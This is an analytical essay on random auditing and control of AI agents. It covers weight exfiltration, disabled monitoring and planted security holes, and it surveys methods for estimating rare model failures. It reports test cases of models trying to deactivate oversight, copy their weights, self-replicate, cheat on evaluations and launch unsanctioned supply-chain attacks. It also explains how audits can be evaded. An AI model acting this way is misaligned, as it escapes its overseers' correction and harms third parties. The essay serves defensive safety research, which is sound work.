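At the end of an audit, GAO's auditors add up how wrong the accounts could still be, counting every untested amount as 100% overstated. A developer who did the same would assume that each unaudited action had done the most harm its access allowed. The total might be tolerable for ordinary code changes, but a single unaudited action that could reach the weights would exceed what the developer could tolerate.

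Recognition failures occur in financial audits too, and the PCAOB counts them as part of *nonsampling risk*.

### When rare checks deter

Even rare checks can deter violations if the penalty is large enough. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

Let *G* be the gain, *F* the penalty and *c* the chance of being caught, and suppose that an offender who is caught also loses the gain. The offence does not pay if

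cF > (1 − c)G

If a cheater has a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 49 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. For example, if a train fare is $3 and inspectors check one passenger in 50, the fine for fare-dodging must be more than $147 on top of the fare. If they checked half the passengers, the fine would only have to exceed $3.

Becker's calculation treats the chance of being caught as fixed. *Inspection games* are mathematical models in which the inspector also chooses a strategy, knowing that the other side may plan a violation around it. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their applications to arms control, insurance and pollution. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the best inspection scheme ideally induces the other side to obey.

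Full compliance is harder to sustain than the simple formula implies. If everyone obeys, inspections find nothing, and an inspector who has to pay for them is tempted to stop. Once inspections stop, violations become profitable again. In the simplest version of the game, neither side can settle on one choice, so the inspector sometimes inspects and the operator sometimes cheats. But if the inspector can commit in advance to a rate slightly above the threshold, the operator does best to obey. An AI developer whose audits had found nothing for a year would be similarly tempted to cut the audit rate.

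Working out a good inspection schedule is also easier than knowing whether it deters violations. For some games in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the best timing depends only on technical figures such as the probability of detection. To predict whether the other side will comply, the inspector also needs to know how much it values a successful violation and how much it fears punishment. For states, these are political judgements. The IAEA treats deterrence as an aim of its inspections but considers it essentially impossible to quantify. For AI models, there is no established way to measure how much they value success or fear punishment.

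Deterrence also requires an actor that weighs consequences. Avenhaus and Krieger exclude quality control and the prevention of random accidents from inspection games for this reason. If an AI system deletes a database because it misread an instruction, a larger penalty would not have prevented the deletion.

### An actor that nobody can punish afterwards

The calculation changes if the penalty only works before the offence succeeds. A passenger without a ticket is still on the train when the inspector arrives, and a company that falsified its accounts still has assets that a court can seize. Other governments can put pressure on the territory and trade of a state caught diverting plutonium, but the state becomes much harder to coerce once it has a bomb, so early detection matters in nuclear safeguards. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this in an inspection game through a *critical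 time*, the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation and still meet the purpose of the agreement.

The critical time ends once a model has copied its weights to an outside computer. An audit the next day may help people understand what happened and look for the copy, but it does not penalize the copy.

Only failed attempts then carry a risk of punishment. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and audits catch a failed one with probability *c*, the attempt does not pay if

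c(1 − s)F > sG

Suppose *c* is 2%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the penalty must be more than about 5.6 times the gain. If nine in ten succeed, it must be more than 450 times the gain. As *s* approaches 1, the required penalty grows without limit.

A developer cannot raise the penalty at will. The harshest response is probably to withdraw the model permanently, which deters the model only to the extent that it values staying in service. If it values staying in service as much as a successful escape, *F* equals *G*. In that case, audits could not deter a model with a better than even chance of success, even if they caught every failed attempt.

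## Three short routes to irreversible harm: copied weights, disabled monitoring and planted security holes

Copying out model weights, switching off monitoring and planting a security hole can each take a single command or a single change to a program. If so, a random audit of 2% of actions has a 2% chance of checking the harmful one. The routes differ in how much time the developer has to respond. The developer probably cannot get copied weights back once the transfer finishes, which may take minutes or months. Monitoring can be switched back on at any time, but the developer cannot audit actions that nobody logged while it was off. A security hole does no damage until somebody uses it, so the developer may have weeks to find and remove it.

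Besides raising the audit rate, developers can therefore increase *b* by designing systems so that the harm takes more separate steps, reduce ρ by limiting what any one step can do, or slow the harm down enough for a verdict to arrive in time.

### Copied weights and control of the model

By 2023, researchers were testing language models for several dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons and finding security flaws. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that a model's ability to copy out its own weights deserved particular attention. His rule of thumb, quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can then retrain the model or turn it off. If the model runs on somebody else's servers, the developer has to ask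 the owner to stop it, and the owner may refuse or not answer.

A model that could copy out its own weights could leave its developer's control. Whether it stayed would depend on how well the developer had aligned it. Random auditing corrects a model by retraining it, so it would work only while the model stayed.

### How long the transfer takes

One command may be enough to start copying the weights, but sending them takes time because the files are so large. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect model weights (RAND, 2024). It notes that the largest models' weights take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

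A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second can send one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 100 days.

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
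| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 500 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | 14 years |

Slowing a transfer does not make a random audit more likely to pick the command that started it. If one command starts a transfer that runs for 100 days, a 2% audit still has a 2% chance of picking that command. Limiting the transfer speed helps more if the model has to restart the transfer every day, because it then has to take 100 bad actions. If verdicts arrive a day after each audited action, a verdict on any of the first 99 can arrive before the last action. The audit has about an 86% chance of picking at least one of those 99.

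The main benefit of an outbound limit is that it gives people time to notice the transfer in other ways. A meter on the connection counts all the data that leaves, so it does not miss transfers through sampling. CyberScoop reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests in July 2026 after it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

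Outbound limits are harder to set for a popular service, because its ordinary output can be larger than the model. A token, which is a word or part of a word, takes up roughly 4 bytes in English. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day therefore allows about 2.5 billion tokens. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of a 1-terabyte model.

Limiting each machine separately does not solve this. If 1,000 machines may each send 10 gigabytes a day and a model can use all of them, it can send a terabyte in 2.4 hours. The developer needs to limit the combined traffic from every machine that can read the weights, and to send users' text through a separate channel that carries nothing else.

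According to *But have the weights left the server*, AI companies generally work hard to keep weights from leaving the servers that run their models, including by limiting outbound bandwidth. Anthropic announced bandwidth limits in May 2025, which it described as preliminary, but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether copying one of its models would take hours or months.

### Steps that come before the copying

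The number of bad actions a model needs to copy out its own weights depends on where its commands run. *But have the weights left the server* describes a common arrangement with three machines. One holds the weights and produces the model's text, another keeps track of the task, and a third runs the commands the model writes. A model that breaks out of the third machine may reach the internet without getting any closer to its weights. For example, OpenAI says that in the July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, its models gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems, which is different from copying out weights.

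Developers can make copying the weights take more steps. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so developers can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. They could also divide the weights among ten machines with separate passwords. If a model had to break into each machine in turn, *b* would be at least 10, and a 2% audit would have an 18% chance of picking at least one of the break-ins, which is much better than 2% but still poor protection.

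Encryption lowers ρ instead, because an encrypted file is useless without its key. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's tool use and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Encrypting saved copies does less to protect the copy in use, since a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that safeguards for a model this capable must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

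A later AISI test gives some idea of how many steps a break-in takes. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with a security firm's help, and gave it many of the protections a careful company would use. It then told AI models to take administrative control of the part used for research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens.

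Suppose the model issued one command per 10,000 tokens, or about 7,300 in total. A random 2% audit would select about 146 of them, or one every six minutes. If auditors recognised even a few as bad and reported them within half an hour, they could stop the attack many hours before it succeeded. If they took a day to report, GPT-6.2 Astra would usually have finished, while GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, would usually still be working. The acceptable reporting delay may therefore be shorter for a newer model.

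These figures assume that auditors sample single commands. If they sampled whole runs, their chance of seeing any part of the break-in would fall to 2%.

The test does not show that a model could take weights from an AI company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

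### Whether anyone can undo the copying

Leike thought exfiltration was "likely impossible to reverse", because copies and backups are easy to make and finding every one is very hard. RAND says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. People leaked those models, but finding every copy is the same problem if a model copies its own weights.

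In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined how AI systems might then multiply outside anyone's control and acquire money and computers. Authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down copies running in hidden groups of computers, according to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

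The counterargument is that a stolen copy does nothing until it runs, and running a large model takes equipment that is expensive and hard to hide. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a 5-terabyte model needs eight such servers, or 64 chips. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the 64 chips cost $160 an hour. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AISI test cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. A developer can spread the cost of its chips over many users, but an escaped copy would have to bear the full cost itself unless it found enough work to keep all 64 busy.

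Paying for computers may therefore be the easiest stage to stop. Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are and refuse suspicious orders. But many companies in many countries rent out chips, and nearly all of them would have to cooperate to stop every suspicious order. A model might also get access to computers through criminals. The cost per chip will probably keep falling, and smaller models need fewer chips.

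METR gave lower priority to one specific test threshold for rogue replication and focused on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations and working without help. This decision about what to measure does not imply that anyone could recall an escaped copy.

Both sides could be right, because nobody can make the weights secret again, but somebody may be able to limit how long a copy runs and how much harm it does. For the coding system in the earlier examples, an unacceptable total is 1,000 units of harm. Suppose an escaped copy does 10 units of harm a day. If authorities always shut it down within 30 days, ρ is 300 and it takes four escapes to cause the disaster. If nobody can shut it down, a single escape passes the limit after 100 days. A developer who cannot be sure of the shutdown has to plan for *b* = 1.

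### What tests of self-replication measure

To replicate by itself, a model would have to obtain its weights and computers to run on, install itself and keep running. AISI tests simplified versions of these steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on a set of 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded in more than 60%.

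The best scores in the third quarter of 2025 differed between the steps.

| Step | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 80% |
| Obtain computers | 84% |
| Install a copy on them | 46% |
| Keep the copy running | 70% |

If one model had all four scores and the steps were independent, it would complete the sequence about 22% of the time. By the earlier formula for failed attempts, a 2% audit with perfect auditors would have about a 7% chance of catching a failed attempt before an attempt succeeded.

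The 22% illustrates how the steps combine and is not a forecast. The scores may come from different models, each score is an average over several tasks, and a model that does one step well is probably better than average at the others. AISI also warns that success on these tasks does not guarantee success in the real world, where a model would have to do the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged that models at the time were unlikely to manage this and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate itself.

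These results are from 2025, and models have since become much better at some of the skills involved. In the Zero Energy test, which most resembles the first step, a model released more than a year later succeeded in every completed run. The later steps may not have become equally easy, because renting computers under a false name and paying for them month after month requires different skills from breaking into a network.

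### Disabled monitoring removes the audit itself

The detection formula assumes a fixed audit rate *p*. If a model can turn off logging or the random selection, one action reduces *p* to zero for every later action.

In the earlier example of a plan with 20 bad actions, a 2% audit has a 33% chance of catching at least one. If the model first turns off the audit, only that first action can be caught, and the chance falls to 2%. It falls to zero if the change also stops auditors from receiving actions already selected for audit. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 10% increases the chance of catching that first action to 10%, but the other 20 still go unaudited.

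Turning off a log may do no damage in itself, but Christiano's definition of ρ includes all the later effects of an action, so ρ here is the most harm the model can do before somebody restores the log. The mathematical guarantees for online training also fail, because they assume that feedback keeps arriving after a known delay, and turning off the log prevents that.

Developers can make ρ much smaller by noticing quickly when audits stop. In the coding system, a 2% audit selects 200 changes a day, or about eight an hour if the system works around the clock. The chance of an hour with no selections is about 1 in 4,000, so an hour with an empty queue is good evidence that something has broken. If an alarm then stops the system, the model can take about 400 unaudited actions instead of an unlimited number. This protects well against harms that take thousands of actions, but the model can still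 complete a harm that takes one action before the alarm goes off.

Counting how many actions are selected for audit would not reveal a fault that affected only a few kinds of action. If 100 of the day's 10,000 changes are dangerous, a uniform 2% audit selects about two of them, and nobody would notice if those two stopped arriving. The graded audit described earlier selects about 95 of the 100, so it would be obvious if they stopped arriving.

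Preventing the model from turning off the audit at all is better still. The developer can keep the logs, the random selection and the retraining system on computers the model cannot access, and require two people to approve any change to them. Disabling the audit would then take several steps, such as breaking into a second system or deceiving both people, and the audit would still be running during each one.

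### Tests of interference with oversight

In 2024, researchers tested whether OpenAI's o1 model would interfere with monitoring. According to results quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card*, o1 tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when it had reason to believe people were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. In 2% of cases where it found memos saying a new model would replace it, it tried to copy out what it took to be its weights.

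If a model fails a test 5% of the time, developers need about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can find faults this common before release. But the 5% rate applies only to the situation the researchers created. In real use, a model that rarely receives such information would interfere far less often, though it might interfere more if it received the information more often or in a more persuasive form.

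By 2026, developers were running far larger tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more than 54,000 simulated tasks like those OpenAI's staff assign. Astra received about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers instructed it to.

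Even 54,000 tasks are too few to rule out a failure that needs to happen only once. If one kind of interference never appeared in those tasks, the rule of three implies that it could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks, or roughly every two days for a system that does 10,000 tasks a day. This calculation assumes that the simulated tasks are a fair sample of real ones. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

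Models more often interfere with test scoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that AI agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. METR was investigating whether AI systems could already start running inside an AI company without permission or supervision. The audit rate for such a deployment would be zero from the start. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a score is weaker evidence than trying to switch off a log, since a model may cheat just to finish its task. But the audit-and-retrain loop also depends on scores, so a model that falsifies them can undermine its own correction without tampering with the monitoring.

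### Security holes and the xz Utils case

A security hole may be only a few characters in a program of a million lines. The harm becomes irreversible later than with copied weights or disabled monitoring, when an intruder uses the hole or when the program reaches computers that the developer cannot update. Until then, anyone who finds the hole can remove it.

A well-known human example is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of free file-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements and eventually gained the authority to publish new versions. Two versions published in February and March 2024 contained the backdoor, which could have let an intruder take control of many of the computers that installed them.

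Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to some of his test machines were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated, found the backdoor and announced it on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of the first affected version. Linux distributors quickly withdrew both versions. The backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that used it.

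A random audit of contributions would probably have missed Jia Tan's backdoor. Jia Tan made hundreds of contributions over more than two years, and only a handful were part of the attack. If five were, an audit of a random 2% would have had about a 10% chance of picking at least one, and the auditor would still have had to recognise it. Freund found the backdoor through its effect on a running computer, not by auditing contributions.

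The 34 days gave people time, but did not reduce the amount of auditing needed. Suppose a developer audits a fresh random 2% of one day's 10,000 changes every night for 34 nights. The chance that at least one sample includes a particular bad change is about 50%. This takes 6,800 audits, while checking half of the changes once would give about the same chance with 5,000. Repeated audits also don't help if the auditors overlook the same flaw each time.

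Time is more useful if the developer limits where new software goes. If a new version runs on only 1% of customers' computers for its first month, a hole in it can harm at most that 1% during the month. For harm that is proportional to the number of computers, ρ is 100 times smaller. The early-release versions of Linux had the same effect in the xz case, because most users had not yet received the affected software. Limiting the release does not help if an intrusion into a single customer's computer would be a disaster.

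Developers can also raise *b* by requiring a second reviewer for code that handles logins, encryption or releases, and by not letting one account both write and publish a change, as Jia Tan's could. If an AI system writes the code and another copy of the same model reviews it, the second review may add little, because both copies may miss the same flaw or cooperate.

The xz case ended well, so it is an unreliable guide to how long such holes usually last. People only know about the backdoors that somebody has found, and those were probably easier to find than the rest.

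### Simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The xz backdoor was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else. AISI has tested whether AI models carry out such attacks without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult security challenges with a specified target. In each scenario, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. Other AI models simulated the computers, the internet and the people, so nothing real was at risk.

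AISI prepared 100 scenarios and ran each five times. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached the test's time limit before that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

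If a model attacks in 29.2% of runs, auditors who read 20 random runs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one attack. But if they audited 2% of runs, an average of 49 attacks would go unaudited before they audited one. If one successful attack can do irreversible harm, the damage would probably be done before the audit revealed the fault in the model.

The attacks took several stages. In the first two, the model studied the outside project and prepared code on its own computer, which affected nothing outside the test. It contacted people only after that. If auditors can check those early stages separately, they have a chance to stop the attack before it harms anybody. If they have a 2% chance of auditing each of five stages, they have about a 10% chance of auditing at least one.

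AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real incident there in July 2026, in which a human maintainer provided some of the protection by refusing the malicious code. When a maintainer reviews every contribution instead of a random sample, *p* is 1 at that point and the outcome depends on *q*.

Clearer instructions also made attempted attacks much less common. AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and tested Astra on the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks. Astra attempted an attack in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could plausibly be between about 3% and 19%. An 8% failure rate on an explicit instruction would be tolerable for many ordinary mistakes, but it is too high for irreversible actions.

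In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. If a person had answered, many of these attacks might have stopped before they affected anyone. Plaut and colleagues study a similar arrangement, in which an agent asks a mentor before a dangerous action, but it fails here because there is no mentor. Asking would not be enough by itself, since Astra also frequently attacked without asking, and the two older models never asked.

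### From a test rate to a deployment rate

In OpenAI's own testing, the two newer models ranked the other way round. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in one of these tests, Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct because the tests used different situations, so a single figure is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

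AISI's 29.2% is also an uncertain measure of what Astra would do in the real world. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes used this to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to some of the attacks. They still consider the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

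To estimate how many such attacks would succeed in deployment, a developer needs three numbers: the share of real runs that resemble the test scenarios, the rate of attacks in those runs, and the share of attacks that safeguards fail to block. Suppose a model carries out 10 million runs, one in 100,000 resembles the scenarios, and safeguards block 99% of attacks. At AISI's rate of 29.2%, the model would attempt about 29 attacks, and an expected 0.3 would get past the safeguards. If one run in 1,000 resembles the scenarios, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 29.

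AISI's test estimates only the middle number. How often the dangerous situation arises depends on users' tasks, and that frequency may change quickly when a developer gives a model internet access or starts using it for security work. The 99% is also hard to establish if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, because a safeguard that has stopped every attack so far may not have been tested against one it would miss.

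## Experiments on estimating and reducing failures too rare to sample

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million actions takes about three million random tests without a failure, by the rule of three. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates that need fewer tests, and some work even if no test has ever failed. In some experiments, most estimates came within a factor of ten of the true value. None yet gives a reliable upper limit on a deployed model's failure rate, because each relies on assumptions about the situations the model will face in use. Those assumptions are least safe if a model acts badly only when it detects a particular situation.

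### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can sometimes measure it without seeing the behaviour. Before a model picks each token, it computes a probability for every token it could pick. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a specific harmful answer gives the chance of that exact answer, even if it is one in a trillion.

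A larger deployment will probably include riskier queries than a small test set does. The forecast estimates how much riskier.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *P* of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each *P* to a score, −ln(−ln *P*), which rises as *P* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
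4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. It implies that −ln *P* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. −ln *P* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase.

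| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

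Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

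Jones and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the irreversible actions discussed earlier. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its weights elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions that told it what kind of assistant to be. They used at most 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among up to 90,000 sets. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on the questions that mattered most, where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The model may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

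A developer needs to know the total risk across all queries as well as the risk from the riskiest one. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of causing an irreversible action, the chance that at least one does is 63%, though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

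All these tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means taking a line fitted to ten points and extending it by six orders of magnitude. The test queries and the "deployment" queries also came from the same source, so the experiments measured the effect of scale but not the effect of a change in what users ask.

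### Making harmful outputs common and correcting for it

Testers can calculate the probability of one exact answer with little compute, but a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. To estimate the chance that it gives any harmful answer, they normally have to sample many answers and judge each one. *Importance sampling* reduces the number they need. They sample from an altered version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then give each harmful answer less weight according to how much the alteration raised its probability.

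Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have had only about a 5% chance of producing any harmful answer.

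*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five openly available models and 313 harmful requests. The researchers altered each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which pushed it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

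Checking only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When Angell and colleagues used ordinary sampling to draw 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced nothing harmful. It therefore supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, but the method's much smaller estimates are largely unchecked. They could be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce. For example, if the original is equally likely to give two kinds of harmful answer and the altered model gives only one, the estimate will probably be half the true rate.

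Errors by the AI judge matter more as the true rate of harmful answers falls. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate, however many samples the testers take. A judge that misses harmful answers makes the estimate too low, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that escapes detection.

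Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One rewording raised the estimate for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a factor of 300 million. A developer who measured only the original wording would have concluded that the request was safe.

### Estimating from what happens inside the model

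So far the randomness has been in the model's output, but a model can also give a fixed answer to each input and fail only on very rare inputs. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, addressed this case in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe without running the model on particular inputs, since the inputs that cause one may be too hard to find.

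Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared both approaches on three very small language models. They chose output tokens that the models produced on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would probably find no examples of a given token.

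Two of the methods used importance sampling, this time searching for inputs that make the rare token more likely. The other two used the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The better of these two split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

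Suppose the rare token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the sample will contain six or seven unusual examples of each part, but almost certainly none with both. Combining the parts in every possible way gives 4.3 billion artificial examples, about 43 of which have both parts unusual. That is 1 in 100 million, the correct rate. If the parts always become unusual together, the estimate is still 1 in 100 million, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is 10,000 times too low.

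Importance sampling did better overall in this comparison, and both approaches beat random sampling. But the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula. They fitted that formula to the true rates of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

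Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a measure of error that needs no such adjustment. They also added a method that reaches the rare event in stages. For example, it could keep the 10% of activations that come closest to producing the token, generate new activations like them, and repeat. Six such stages would reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

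Which method is better depends on how heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates. If they count equally, Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate than the others on two of the three models and about as accurate as the recombining method on the third. If underestimates count much more heavily, the recombining method does better than theirs because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about irreversible harm would probably prefer that bias, but a method that usually overestimates can still underestimate the probability of the one event that matters.

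Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. The method generates activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any text the model could receive. Even the true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion runs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. The largest model had four layers and produced a single token per input, making it far simpler than an AI system that works on a computer for hours.

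*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a later Alignment Research Center paper co-written by Christiano, describes a method that uses no samples. The method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer of the network changes their averages, their spread and how far they depart from a bell curve. With about as much computing as 5,695 random samples need, the typical error of its estimates was under 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000.

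Those networks had random weights, though, and training creates structure that the calculation does not account for. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with networks chosen to defeat the estimate.

### Training against the worst cases

Adversarial training tries to reduce rare failures instead of measuring them. People or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a separate classifier model had to block any continuation that injured a character. Each injury it let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

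The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary examples. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to recognise, another AI model paraphrased them, and the contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested word changes. Retraining on all these examples roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The injuries that contractors got past the retrained classifier also tended to be less blatant, although the researchers could still find blatant ones that it missed.

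On ordinary continuations, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement. Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

The classifier therefore missed about one injury in every 50,000 ordinary continuations, but a person with the right tool could cause a miss in under half an hour. The miss rate is useful if failures happen by chance, and the search time is useful if somebody is looking for them.

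Adversarial training still corrects only the kinds of failure that the search finds. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. Some researchers search for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of its inputs, which can work even when the input that would cause the failure is hard to find.

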